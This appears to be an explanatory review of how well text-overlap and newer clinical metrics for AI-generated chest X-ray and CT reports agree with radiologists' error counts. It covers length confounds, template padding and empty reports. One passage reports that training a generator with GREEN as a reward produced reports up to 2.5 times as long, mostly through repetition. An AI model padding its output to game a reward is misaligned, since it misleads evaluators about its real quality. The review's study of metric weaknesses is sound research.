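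CheXTR's fixed sentences show the opposite effect, where adding text raises the score. *Radiological Report Generation as Grounded Set Prediction* tests a bare version that writes only one sentence per predicted finding. A second version also adds a stock denial for any of six commonly denied findings missing from the prediction. On MIMIC-CXR, this raised GREEN from 0.144 to 0.274, while the label F1 was almost unchanged (0.598 and 0.596). The denials are of some use to a referring doctor, but the system did no further image analysis to produce them.

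Even two normal reports can score quite differently. CheXTR predicted no findings for 1,389 of the 3,198 OpenI studies, so each of its two writers returned its own fixed normal report. The two texts have identical disease labels and would tell a reader the same thing, but the language model's version scored 0.098 higher on GREEN and 0.077 lower on RadGraph F1. The language model had kept the phrasing of the MIMIC-CXR reports it learned from. Because both reports were fixed, this compares only one pair of texts.

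### Correct reports that score low

A good report can also score lower because of how it is written. In a 2021 paper, Pino and colleagues made up three short candidate reports to show this. The reference, "Heart size is mildly enlarged. Small right pneumothorax is seen", has 12 tokens, counting full stops.

| Candidate | Words | Label F1 | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Heart size is normal. No pneumothorax is seen." | 10 | 0 | **0.49** | **0.72** |
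| "The cardiac silhouette is enlarged. No pneumothorax." | 9 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| "Mild cardiomegaly. Pneumothorax on right lung." | 8 | **1** | 0.08 | 0.29 |

The ranking is exactly backwards. The first candidate is wrong on both counts and would leave a collapsed lung untreated. The last is correct, but its longest common subsequence with the reference is one word and two full stops.

The correct candidate is also the shortest, so part of its BLEU loss comes from length. Four of its eight words match, giving a precision of 0.5, and its brevity penalty is 0.61. The wrong candidate has a precision of 0.8 and a penalty of 0.82. Wording alone would make the wrong candidate's BLEU-1 score 1.6 times as high, and the difference in length raises that ratio to 2.2. Wording explains the whole ROUGE-L gap, because the correct candidate has only three words that match in order and would score even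 lower if it were as long as the wrong one.

*X-ray Made Simple* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) has a longer list of such sentence pairs from radiology reports, some with the same meaning in different words and others with different meanings in similar words.

| Score | Same meaning, different words | Different meaning, similar words |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.192 | 0.644 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.066 | 0.312 |
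| ROUGE-L | 0.341 | 0.581 |
| METEOR | 0.386 | 0.627 |

All of the scores favour the pairs that disagree. Zhao and colleagues chose the pairs for this property, so the table can't indicate how often such pairs turn up in a real test set. It does show that METEOR's stems and synonyms don't prevent the problem. Working through a few of the pairs by hand, without punctuation, separates two causes that the averages combine:

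| Reference | Candidate | Same meaning | Precision | Brevity penalty | BLEU-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There is no focal consolidation, effusion, or pneumothorax" | "There is a definite focal consolidation, no pneumothorax is appreciated" | No | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 |
| "The impression is that there's no acute cardiac or pulmonary process" | "Impression: No acute cardiopulmonary process" | Yes | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
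| "The cardiomediastinal silhouette appears stable" | "The cardiac and mediastinal silhouettes are grossly stable" | Yes | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |

In the first pair, the candidate reports a consolidation, often a sign of pneumonia, that the reference rules out. Both contain the word "no", but it applies to different things. The two correct candidates score about equally low. Four of the five words in "Impression: No acute cardiopulmonary process" match, but it scores low because it has only five words to the reference's eleven. The sentence about the silhouette is long enough to avoid the brevity penalty, but it scores low because its wording differs from the reference's. Adjusting for length would raise the score of the short impression but not that of the paraphrase.

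Dawidowicz, Hirsch and Tal (2024), in *Image-aware Evaluation of Generated Medical Reports*, separated these causes by making one targeted change at a time to the radiologists' reports from 440 MIMIC-CXR studies.

| Change to the radiologist's report | Examples | BLEU-1 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the sentence with the disease | 238 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Remove an unimportant sentence | 119 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
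| Change the location of a finding | 187 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| Change the severity of a finding | 95 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Blank out a filler word | 133 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.65 |

Deleting the disease lowers the scores no more than deleting a remark such as "called the nurse". Length predicts both results well. For a report that keeps 77% of its words, the truncated-report formulas with β = 1.2 give a ROUGE-L of 0.85 and a BLEU-1 of 0.74, almost exactly the measured scores. The other three edits keep the length fixed, and their scores barely depend on whether the changed word mattered.

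Dawidowicz and colleagues also wrote one standard normal report from the most common normal sentences and compared it with 207 references that had no abnormal findings, so both reports in every comparison were correct. The average scores were 0.33 for BLEU-1, 0.15 for BLEU-4, 0.33 for ROUGE-L and 0.18 for METEOR. An abnormal report with its disease deleted therefore scores more than twice as high on BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR as a correct normal report that is worded differently from its reference. The two experiments used different references, but the choice of patients is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A score of 0.33 is also poor in absolute terms, and a template that reaches it looks good only because trained systems score about the same.

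Correct detail that the reference lacks can lower BLEU-1 and ROUGE-L more than a clinical error does. Suppose a candidate copies the 14-word effusion reference from the first section in full and adds ten correct words that the radiologist left out: "atelectasis at the right lung base and old rib fractures". This padded report gets a BLEU-1 of 14/24 = 0.58 and a ROUGE-L F1 of 0.74, while candidate A, which denies the effusion, gets 0.78 and 0.85. METEOR ranks the two correctly, with 0.93 for the padded report and 0.79 for candidate A.

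Writing style affects scores even when the findings are known almost perfectly. One experiment gave CheXTR's sentence templates the findings that a language model, with checks by an expert reviewer, had extracted from the radiologist's own report. This involved no image analysis, so the diagnosis could hardly be wrong. The comparison below sets the results against those of CheXOne, which had to find everything in the image. Lower scores are better on RadCliQ, which includes BLEU-2.

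| Report on MIMIC-CXR | Label F1 | GREEN | RadGraph F1 | RadCliQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's findings, bare sentences | 0.800 | 0.254 | 0.258 | 1.15 |
| The same with six stock denials | 0.801 | 0.357 | 0.309 | 1.05 |
| The same with tuned phrasing | **0.842** | **0.422** | **0.360** | **0.76** |
| CheXOne, from the image | 0.592 | 0.317 | 0.300 | 0.98 |

When written in bare sentences, the report that contains the radiologist's own findings scores worse than CheXOne's on three of the four metrics. Some penalty is fair because it omits negative findings, and its input also covers the impression, while the metrics compare it only with the findings section. But adding stock negative statements and tuning the phrasing reverses the order on all three. The negative statements alone lift GREEN and RadGraph F1 above CheXOne's scores, while RadCliQ stays worse until the sentences resemble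 those of the radiologists.

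## Do the scores agree with radiologists once report length is held fixed?

Edited sentences and template reports show that the scores can go wrong, but not how often they do on ordinary reports. To measure that, researchers compare the scores with radiologists' judgements of the same reports. Most of these comparisons use the *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset* (Yu, Endo and colleagues, 2023). BLEU first appeared to agree fairly well with the ReXVal radiologists, but most of that agreement probably came from comparing long reports with short ones. The evidence is mixed on how much agreement remains once length is held fixed.

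### Six radiologists and 200 reports

Yu and colleagues drew 50 studies at random from the MIMIC-CXR test set and collected four candidate reports for each. The candidates were radiologists' reports on other patients, not AI-generated text. A program retrieved them from the training set by taking the report that scored highest against the reference on each of BLEU-2, BERTScore, RadGraph F1 and CheXbert vector similarity. The last metric compares the numerical representations a disease-labelling model gives the two reports. All the texts were impression sections.

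Six board-certified radiologists then saw each reference with its four candidates in random order, without knowing which metric had picked which candidate. They counted errors in six categories:

- a false finding
- an omitted finding
- a wrong location
- a wrong severity
- a comparison with an earlier X-ray that the reference does not make
- an omitted comparison with an earlier X-ray

They also marked each error as clinically significant or insignificant. An "error" here is a departure from the reference report, so a true statement that the original radiologist left out counts as a false finding.

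The usual measure of agreement is Kendall's tau, the share of report pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, adjusted for ties. A tau of 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. Below, a positive tau always means that reports with higher scores had fewer errors.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RaTEScore*, quote the published results for ReXVal. BLEU had a tau of 0.462, against 0.499 for CheXbert vector similarity, 0.511 for BERTScore and 0.515 for RadGraph F1. Without ties, a tau of 0.462 would mean BLEU ordered 73% of the pairs as the radiologists did. On these figures, BLEU, which only counts shared words, did almost as well as metrics designed for medical text.

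### Longer reports collect more errors

The 200 candidates form 19,900 pairs, but only 300 of them (six per study) compare two candidates for the same X-ray. The other 98.5% compare reports on different patients, whose references can differ greatly in length.

Report length affects both the metric scores and the number of errors radiologists count. "No acute cardiopulmonary process" is the most common impression in the training set, so a search for a match finds identical text, with a BLEU of 1 and no errors. A long impression on a very ill patient might contain a dozen statements, and no other patient's report will match all of them, so even the best candidate has a low BLEU and several errors. A metric can therefore appear to agree with radiologists because it separates easy patients from difficult ones, even if it can't identify the better of two reports on the same patient.

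Suppose one patient has a short reference and another a long one, with two candidates each:

| Candidate | BLEU | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Short reference, first candidate | 0.90 | 1 |
| Short reference, second candidate | 0.80 | 0 |
| Long reference, first candidate | 0.30 | 5 |
| Long reference, second candidate | 0.20 | 4 |

For each patient, BLEU gives the higher score to the candidate with more errors. But it correctly orders all four pairs that compare candidates from different patients, so its pooled result is four correct pairs out of six, or 67%.

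Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026), in *RadRef*, found that the radiologists' error count in ReXVal correlates with report length alone at a tau of 0.546. That is higher than any metric in the table by Zhao and colleagues, including their own RaTEScore at 0.527. The comparison is rough because Schwartz and colleagues counted only false findings and omissions. Still, sorting the reports from shortest to longest would rank them about as well as the best of those metrics.

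When Zhao and colleagues examined the cases where RaTEScore and the radiologists disagreed most, they noticed that ReXVal treats one error in a single sentence the same as one error in a twenty-sentence report.

### Comparing reports on the same X-ray

Schwartz and colleagues removed most of the effect by comparing only candidates for the same X-ray. They counted a pair as correct if the metric gave the higher score to the candidate with fewer errors, averaged over the six radiologists. They left out pairs with tied scores, so guessing would get 50% of pairs right.

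| Metric | False findings | Omissions | Both combined | Tau, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 42.2% | 49.1% | **45.1%** | −0.09 |
| ROUGE-L | 46.1% | 51.9% | **50.2%** | 0.00 |
| BERTScore | 56.0% | 55.3% | 57.5% | 0.13 |
| RadGraph F1 | 67.2% | 49.7% | 65.3% | 0.28 |

When all the studies were pooled, BLEU-4 ordered 70.7% of pairs of reports correctly. Every metric that uses a reference did better with pooling, by 7.1 to 25.6 percentage points, and BLEU-4 gained the most. When both reports in a pair were for the same X-ray, neither BLEU-4 nor ROUGE-L differed significantly from guessing, while two newer metrics, GREEN and CRIMSON, ordered 73.9% and 76.9% of pairs correctly.

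In another check, Schwartz and colleagues reassigned the candidate reports at random 20 times and recalculated the agreement each time. RadGraph F1's agreement with the radiologists was 3.5 standard deviations higher on the real reports than on the shuffled ones, compared with 1.4 for ROUGE-L and −0.1 for BLEU-4. BLEU-4 therefore agreed with the radiologists no better on the real reports than on the shuffled ones.

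These results come from only 50 studies, so the margin of error is wide. RadRef, Schwartz and colleagues' new metric, ordered 73.1% of pairs correctly, with a 95% confidence interval from 61% to 84%. If the interval for BLEU-4 is about as wide, the data are compatible with weak agreement as well as with none. BLEU-4's score of 45.1% is not good evidence that it does worse than chance.

Comparing reports on the same X-ray holds the patient and the reference fixed, which removes the largest source of variation. The candidates can still differ in length, though, and a long one can contain more false findings than a short one.

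### Did the choice of candidates work against BLEU?

In each study, one candidate was chosen because it had the highest BLEU-2 in the whole training set. BLEU-4 will usually rank that candidate first, since the two versions of BLEU are closely related. The candidate appears in three of the study's six pairs, so for half of the test, BLEU-4 will usually agree with the radiologists only when they preferred that candidate to one chosen using another metric.

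The scores often disagreed with the radiologists. On average, the radiologists counted 0.81 false findings in the candidates chosen by BLEU score, against 0.48 for those chosen by BERTScore and 0.43 for those chosen by RadGraph. Searching more than 180,000 reports for the highest BLEU will turn up texts that share many words with the reference by chance, which lowers BLEU's result within a study.

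The effect could be large. As a made-up example, if BLEU-4 agreed with radiologists on 30% of the pairs that include its own pick and on 60% of the others, its overall agreement would be 45%, almost exactly the measured figure. BLEU-4 could therefore order ordinary reports somewhat better than chance and still get this result.

However, RadGraph F1 still ordered 65.3% of the pairs correctly, even though one report in each study was picked for scoring highly on it. The design penalises a metric only when poor reports can score highly on it, which is a real weakness in the metric. A team that trains a generator to raise its BLEU is also searching for high-scoring text, so the ReXVal result is a fair warning for that team. It probably understates how well BLEU compares two generators that nobody tuned on it.

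ROUGE-L was not used to select any candidates and still did no better than guessing. This only weakly supports the harsher reading, because ROUGE-L rewards many of the same shared words as BLEU and would often give the BLEU-selected candidate the higher score too.

Yu and colleagues label each candidate with the metric that retrieved it, so a researcher could test this directly by dropping the candidates BLEU retrieved and recalculating the agreement on the remaining 150 pairs. The result would still apply only to fairly good reports. Yu and colleagues warn that the set may not represent generated reports that differ greatly from the reference.

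### A second dataset with the opposite pattern

Xu and colleagues, who built the RadEval scoring package, also released a set of reports in which radiologists counted the errors. It covers 208 studies with three candidate reports each, 624 in all. The text is the findings in 148 of the studies and the impression in the other 60.

Here pooling hides BLEU's agreement with the radiologists. Over all 624 reports, the tau between BLEU and clinically significant errors is −0.03, indistinguishable from zero. Within studies it is 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.27. If there were no ties, that would mean BLEU ranks about 58% of pairs in the right order. For findings alone, BLEU's tau is 0.17. ROUGE's pooled tau is 0.04, also indistinguishable from zero, but its tau within studies is 0.22 for impressions alone.

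BLEU's within-study result covers only 89 of the 208 studies, while BERTScore's covers 188. Both metrics were compared with the same error counts, so BLEU's scores are probably why the other studies are missing. BLEU-4 can't rank three short candidates that all score zero. BLEU's 0.15 may therefore come from the studies where it works best.

The mixture of sections could explain why pooling had the opposite effect here. Impressions are short and give a radiologist less to mark as wrong, but their BLEU-4 is also often zero. Pooling them with long findings sections therefore adds texts with both low scores and few errors, which cancels some of the agreement within studies. In ReXVal, all the texts were impressions, and the shortest ones had near-perfect matches in the training set. A pooled correlation depends heavily on which reports are in the pool, so neither pooled figure is a good guide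 to BLEU's behavior on another test set.

### Two radiologists reading generated reports

Schwartz and colleagues also tested the metrics on generated reports, which ReXVal lacks. They took 100 other MIMIC-CXR studies and generated one report for each, half with MAIRA-2 and half with LLaVA-Rad. Two board-certified radiologists viewed each X-ray beside its generated and original reports, which were unlabeled and in random order. They marked omissions and false findings against the image. They ignored boilerplate and comparisons with earlier scans, and recorded a wrong side or severity as an omission.

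The table below shows the share of generated-report pairs that each metric ranked in the same order as each reader did. The last row uses the other reader's counts in place of a metric.

| Ranking by | Omissions, reader 1 | Omissions, reader 2 | False findings, reader 1 | False findings, reader 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 63.4% | 53.5% | 47.4% | 62.7% |
| ROUGE-L | 58.2% | 53.0% | 44.6% | 65.7% |
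| The other reader | 65.6% | 62.7% | 71.0% | 57.5% |

BLEU-4 agrees with reader 1 on omissions almost as well as reader 2 does, and it agrees with reader 2 on false findings better than reader 1 does. These figures look much better for BLEU-4 than ReXVal's.

But this comparison doesn't hold length fixed. Each X-ray has only one generated report, and the radiologist's report is the reference, so every pair compares two different patients. A patient with many abnormalities tends to have a long reference and more findings for the generator to omit. If the generator writes reports of similar length for everyone, BLEU's brevity penalty is also heaviest for that patient. BLEU-4 could then agree with the readers on omissions without detecting any particular omission. Two generated reports for each X-ray would allow a proper test.

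The readers' disagreement is another limit. Schwartz and colleagues measured it with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in error counts that comes from real differences between reports rather than from the reader. It was 0.21 for a single reader and 0.35 for the average of both. Because the counts are mostly noise, no metric can agree closely with them. With 100 reports, the study is also too small to separate the metrics from each other on omissions. BLEU-4's tau was 0.03 below RadRef's, with an interval from 0.21 below to 0.14 above, and no other metric differed significantly from RadRef either.

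ReXVal's six radiologists also disagreed with one another. In *ReEvalMed*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated the average correlation between pairs of radiologists for each error category and each group of candidates. It ranged from 0.12 to 0.55 for significant errors and from −0.06 to 0.32 for insignificant ones. Averaging six readers removes more of the noise from such disagreement than averaging two, which is one reason to give ReXVal more weight than its 50 studies might suggest.

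### Edits whose seriousness is known in advance

Researchers can avoid noisy error counts by adding errors to reports themselves. Li and colleagues started from 70 radiologists' reports and used a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to change one aspect at a time, such as the location, severity or size of a finding. Clinicians checked all 400 resulting pairs, half with a clinically significant error and half with a harmless change. A good metric would score the pairs with harmless changes higher than those with significant errors.

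| Metric | Significant error | Harmless change |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 78.5 | 41.9 |
| ROUGE-L | 87.9 | 66.0 |
| METEOR | 89.4 | 70.2 |

All three metrics score the pairs with a significant error much higher than the harmless pairs, but much of the gap comes from how the pairs were built. Li and colleagues kept most of the surrounding report in the pairs with a significant error, and often cut the harmless pairs down to the changed phrase. They did this to stop metrics from giving high scores just because the rest of the report matched. One wrong word in a 60-word report leaves 98% of the words matching, while one changed word in a four-word phrase leaves 75%. The averages therefore reflect both the seriousness of the edit and the length of the text around it.

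Wording also affects the scores. Rewriting "New left retrocardiac opacity" as "New opacity behind the heart on the left side" keeps the meaning but gives a BLEU-1 of only 0.33.

Very short texts produce the most extreme result. BLEU averaged 90 for significant errors in severity and 0 for harmless changes in severity. One such harmless change turns "Severe cardiomegaly" into "Moderate-to-severe cardiomegaly", which is too short to contain a matching run of four words.

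The pairs with significant errors are a cleaner test because they keep their context. The table below shows the average scores for errors about location, severity, description and change since an earlier scan. It also shows the scores that the length formulas give an otherwise perfect report that is a fifth shorter or longer than its reference.

| Metric | Finding omitted | Formula, a fifth shorter | Finding invented | Formula, a fifth longer |
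|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 75 | 78 | 84 | 83 |
| ROUGE-L | 90 | 89 | 92 | 91 |
| METEOR | 85 | 82 | 97 | 98 |

The formulas use no medical information, yet they come within three points of every measured score. The amount of text an edit adds or removes is enough to explain these averages. An invented finding lowers a report's METEOR score by only three points.

Li and colleagues also arranged edits in five steps of increasing severity, from changes of style to contradictions. Scores on all the metrics rose between the second step (a harmless factual slip) and the third (one significant error), and again between the fourth (several significant errors) and the fifth (a contradiction). In both cases the more serious step changed less text, and they attribute the higher scores to this. Each step had only four pairs of reports, so the exact scores mean little.

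### CT reports and a small Italian study

CT reports are longer and more varied than chest X-ray reports. In *CTest-Metric*, Sharma, Bejar and colleagues (2026) trained seven generators on the CT-RATE collection and scored their reports with eight metrics. For each generator, they picked the 25 cases on which the metrics disagreed most, and clinical experts rated these 175 reports.

The experts' ratings had rank correlations of 0.26 to 0.35 with BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore, compared with 0.53 for RadGraph F1 and 0.70 for GREEN. Selecting cases where the metrics disagree strongly probably lowers some of these correlations, because at least some of the metrics must then disagree with the expert. The correlations therefore don't apply to a typical test set. The 175 cases also come from many patients, and the correlations don't adjust for report length.

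In a second test, Sharma and colleagues had a language model rephrase the generated reports without changing their meaning. Scores on the general text metrics fell by 1% to 49%, depending on the metric and the generator. RadGraph F1 was also unstable, changing by anywhere from −42% to +69%. Rephrasing can also change a report's length, so the new wording may not account for the whole fall.

In a third test, a language model added one, two or many factual errors to the radiologists' own reports. With one error, all the metrics stayed close to their scores for a perfect copy, and they fell clearly only when there were many. GREEN, for example, fell by 0.08 after one error and by 0.61 after many. The model mostly swapped left and right or reversed a negation, and nobody independently checked its edits. Swapping one word changes very little of the text in a long CT report, so this test is hard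 for any metric that counts words.

*Automatic Radiology Report Generation*, by Santomauro, Gallesio and colleagues, describes a smaller study in Italy, presented in June 2025. Two radiologists, both co-authors, compared 50 generated reports with the X-rays and the original reports, and judged that 47 could be evaluated. They counted false findings, omissions, wrong locations and wrong severities. Each found no errors in 29 of the 47 reports, and on average they found 0.77 and 0.53 errors per report, respectively.

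BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L both fell as the number of errors rose, but Santomauro and colleagues describe the Kendall correlation as "not very high". They note that scores varied widely among reports with few errors, and attribute this to the many ways of wording a correct finding.

The study could hardly have found a strong relation, because for each of the two readers, 406 of the 1,081 possible pairs consist of two error-free reports. Those pairs have no correct order to compare a metric's ranking against. Each patient has only one generated report, so differences in report length between patients could have contributed to the correlation that did appear.

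### What is known about METEOR

Researchers test METEOR against radiologists less often than BLEU or ROUGE-L. Schwartz et al., Xu et al. and Santomauro et al. all left it out of their comparisons, so none of the results for reports on the same X-ray apply to it.

The most useful evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, who collected 1,856 pairs of reports covering nine types of scan and 22 parts of the body. Radiologists rated each candidate from 0 to 5 by the approximate share of its content that was correct. Unlike an error count, a share doesn't automatically rise with length, so this rating removes part of the length confound. But the comparisons are still between different patients, and between types of scan whose reports differ greatly in length.

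| Metric | Kendall's tau with ratings | Meaning test |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.289 | 11.9% |
| ROUGE-L | 0.396 | 11.7% |
| METEOR | **0.422** | **16.8%** |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.439 | 46.3% |

METEOR has the best tau of the three word-overlap scores and comes close to RadGraph F1. Zhao and colleagues credit its use of synonyms. Its heavy weight on recall could also help, since radiologists are likely to give a low rating to a candidate that leaves out much of the reference. METEOR may also have had an easier test than BLEU and ROUGE-L, because the candidates were the reports that scored highest on BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore, CIDEr (another word-overlap score) or RaTEScore, and none were chosen by METEOR score.

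The last column comes from a separate test on 847 reports. A language model rewrote each report twice, once with synonyms that kept the meaning and once with the meaning reversed. The percentage is how often the metric gave the higher score to the version with the same meaning. Guessing would be right half the time, but METEOR was right on only about one report in six. Reversing a report's meaning often changes fewer words than rewording it, and METEOR's synonym matching put it only about five percentage points ahead of BLEU and ROUGE-L.

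## Which newer metrics and checks catch these errors?

Newer metrics compare the medical findings in two reports, which avoids most of the problems caused by paraphrasing and sentence order. Report length and omissions can still affect the scores, because every metric needs a rule for how to treat missing or extra statements. Simple counts reveal much of what the metrics miss, and a research team can publish them beside its scores.

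### How five newer metrics score a report

**RadGraph-F1** uses a program to extract medical terms, such as "effusion" and "right", and the relations between them from both reports, then computes the F1 of their overlap. Xu and colleagues note that the metric can only be as good as the program that extracts the terms. Length affects the score as it does in ROUGE-L F1, but is counted in medical terms instead of words, so true additions that the reference lacks lower the score.

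Very short answers can score zero. In an example from *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026), the reference report for a neck X-ray describes a displaced vertebra, narrowed discs and worn joints. A generator answered "Cervical spondylosis", the name for this kind of wear. The answer was clinically acceptable but scored 0 on RadGraph-F1, ROUGE-L and BLEU. Mall and colleagues work for the company Harrison.ai and use such examples to argue for their own metric.

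**RadCliQ** is a weighted sum of BLEU-2, BERTScore, CheXbert vector similarity and RadGraph-F1, and lower values are better. It includes BLEU-2's brevity penalty. The weights may also reflect report length, because they come from a model fitted to radiologists' error counts, which rise with report length in ReXVal.

**GREEN** uses a language model that reads both reports, counts clinically significant errors in six categories and describes each one. Repeated text can raise its score. When Corbière, Machado and colleagues (*RadMatch*, 2026) repeated the full text of each of the 200 ReXVal candidates, GREEN rose by 0.08 on average, presumably because the language model credited the same statements twice. They also cite the CheXalign project, which used GREEN as a training reward and produced reports up to 2.5 times as long, mostly through repetition.

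**CRIMSON** scores abnormal findings only. Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, have a language model extract the abnormal findings from both reports and give each a weight w: 1 if it is urgent, 0.5 if it would change the patient's treatment but is not urgent, 0.25 if it is minor, and 0 if it is harmless or expected at the patient's age. A finding that appears in both reports earns

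credit = w × w ÷ (w + e)

where e is 0.5 for every significant mistake about it, such as the wrong side. The score is then

S = (total credit − weight of false findings) ÷ weight of the reference's findings

If S is negative, a second formula compresses it so that it never reaches −1. The score becomes −A ÷ (1 + A), where A is the weight of false findings minus the total credit.

**RadMatch**, a metric by Corbière and colleagues, uses a language model to list the findings in each report, including normal ones. It then pairs findings that describe the same thing and grades each difference using fixed rules and the language model. Its main result is the number of clinically significant errors per report, so lower is better. An extra finding counts as an error only if it is abnormal. An omission counts unless the missing statement is a routine normal one. For example, omitting "no pulmonary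 embolism" is an error if the doctor ordered the scan to look for an embolism.

Suppose the reference contains one abnormality that matters, a moderate right pleural effusion with a CRIMSON weight of 0.5, and only routine normal statements besides. The two formulas give:

| Candidate | CRIMSON | RadMatch, significant errors |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate right pleural effusion | 1 | 0 |
| Moderate left pleural effusion | 0.50 | 1 |
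| Right effusion and an invented tension pneumothorax | −0.33 | 1 |
| No pleural effusion | 0 | 1 |
| Blank | 0 | 1 |

Both metrics rank the correct report first, however short it is. Neither distinguishes an empty report from one that wrongly rules out the effusion, which is more dangerous. RadMatch records the type of each error, so a team can count wrongly ruled-out findings separately.

Padding a report improves its score much less with RadMatch than with GREEN. In the same test on ReXVal, repeating a report added 0.02 errors on average, and five stock normal statements added 0.08. Three vague abnormal statements added 2.3, as they should.

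### Word count as a rival metric

Corbière and colleagues also tested a much simpler measure, the number of words in the candidate report. The table shows agreement (Kendall's tau) with radiologists' error counts on four sets of reports. Each figure pools reports on different patients.

| Score | ReXVal | RadEval's expert set | RadPref | Body CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadMatch | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
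| Same language model, asked once for an error count | **0.81** | **0.56** | 0.76 | **0.66** |
| CRIMSON | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| GREEN | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.16 |
| Word count | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.02 |

RadEval's expert set is the collection of 624 generated reports described in the previous section. RadPref has two candidates for each of 100 chest X-ray reports. For the body CT set, a language model rewrote 100 reports three times each, adding up to seven errors per copy while keeping length and style the same across error levels.

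Length alone again does well on ReXVal, within 0.03 of GREEN. On RadEval's expert set, word count does as well as CRIMSON and better than GREEN. In the body CT set, where word count carries no information, CRIMSON and RadMatch still agree fairly well with the radiologists. GREEN's agreement is low there, but its original version covered only chest X-rays, so the unfamiliar type of scan may explain the drop better than length does.

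Simply asking for an error count does as well as RadMatch on three of the sets and better on the body CT set. RadMatch's three stages let readers trace each error to a pair of sentences, but they don't by themselves bring the score closer to the radiologists'.

### What happens when the report is empty

Schwartz and colleagues compared the scores of an empty report and MAIRA-2's generated report for each of 150 MIMIC-CXR studies. The empty report got one point for each study on which it scored higher and half a point for a tie.

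| Metric | Empty report's share of points | Points out of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 90.7% | 136 |
| CRIMSON | 54.7% | 82 |
| CheXbert-F1 | 21.0% | 31.5 |
| GREEN | 10.7% | 16 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 6.7% | 10 |
| BLEU-4 | 1.0% | 1.5 |

BLEU-4 comes out best here almost automatically, because an empty text scores 0 and no text can score lower. The 1.5 points must therefore come from three ties. The test doesn't measure how well BLEU-4 ranks two real reports, and on ReXVal BLEU-4 did that no better than chance. The comparison also scored reports one at a time, so it avoids the problem of pooled BLEU hiding blank reports.

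A high figure for CRIMSON is partly a result of its design. Baharoon and colleagues gave a normal template a score of zero, reasoning that a radiologist starts from one and adds the abnormal findings. A negative score means that the draft would probably take more work to correct than the template would. If the scores are right, MAIRA-2's reports were often no better than a template on this scale, so the figure reflects MAIRA-2's performance as well as the metric's design. But CRIMSON ignores normal statements, so it gives a blank page the same score as a template, even though the template contains useful negative findings.

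CRIMSON can reward an empty report in a second way. Its formula gives 1 when the reference contains no abnormality with a weight above zero and the candidate invents none. A system that produced only empty reports would therefore average at least the share of normal patients in the test set. Its average would be about 0.39 on OpenI, where 39% of the references have no finding by the earlier estimate, and only about 0.06 on MIMIC-CXR.

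The BERTScore result is harder to accept, whatever one thinks a report is for. Schwartz and colleagues don't explain it, but BERTScore gives almost any text a high score, so small differences decide the ranking. In the examples from Mall and colleagues, "Cervical spondylosis" scores 0.819, and so does "Cannot be determined from this image", a refusal to answer a question about a dislocated shoulder. A correct chest report scores 0.855 and a wrong one for the same X-ray scores 0.843. In the documentation for Xu and colleagues' software, changing "No pleural effusion" to "Pleural effusion" still gives a BERTScore of 0.893. The same edit halves RadGraph-F1 and lowers CRIMSON to −0.333, the value its formula gives for one false finding of weight 0.5.

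Metrics that count errors can also rate an empty report above a written one, because an empty report makes no false claims. Using RadMatch on MIMIC-CXR, Corbière and colleagues counted 2.86 significant errors per study for an empty report, all of them omissions. Two of the ten generators they tested had more, Lingshu-32B with 3.01 and MedGemma 27B with 3.31. MedGemma 27B correctly reported 27% of the significant findings, but it also added 1.22 unsupported claims per report.

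Empty reports did even better on CT scans. Across four collections, 38 of the 41 combinations of generator and collection left more significant errors than an empty report. This ranking depends on treating invented and missed findings as equally bad. Corbière and colleagues also varied the weights in the comparison with the normal template. With equal weights, 2 of the 41 combinations beat the template, and with a quarter of the weight on unsupported claims, 13 did. Publishing missed and invented findings separately, along with the share of significant findings the system got right, lets readers choose their own weights and see that an empty report has a recall of 0.

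### A score that compares the report with the image

Schwartz and colleagues designed the metric RadRef, which needs no reference report, so that an empty report scores exactly zero. A model that can read images estimates the probability of each of 69 chest findings from the X-ray. To keep the model from answering yes by default, RadRef prompts it with both "Is it present?" and "Is the chest free of it?" and averages the answers. A second model writes five free-form descriptions of the X-ray, and a finding that recurs in them gets a higher probability.

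Another language model then sorts the report's statements into findings asserted, denied or not mentioned. If I is the probability from the image, each finding adds

- I − 0.75 if the report asserts it
- 0.25 − I if the report denies it
- 0 if the report leaves it out

If a pleural effusion has a probability of 0.80, asserting it adds 0.05 to the score, denying it subtracts 0.55, and omitting it has no direct penalty. Unlike CRIMSON and RadMatch, this scoring distinguishes a false denial from an omission. The program then weights each finding by its relevance to the doctor's question and by the image model's certainty, adds the weighted scores, and divides by the highest total a report on that X-ray could get, before a final adjustment for uncertainty.

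A blank report scores zero. On 500 studies, the median score was 0.070 for radiologists' reports, 0.043 for LLaVA-Rad and 0.037 for MAIRA-2, but 23.4% of the radiologists' reports scored below zero. Nobody checked those cases individually. Some radiologists may have been wrong, but the image model is a more likely cause, because replacing it with another changed the share of reports below zero by 15.4 percentage points.

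The score can still reward a report for saying more. Denying an unlikely disease earns credit, so a normal template would often score above zero, even though it is the same for every patient. In a worked example, MAIRA-2's report scores 0.04 in total, and its correct statement that there is no pneumothorax contributes 0.08. Without that statement, the report would have scored lower than an empty one.

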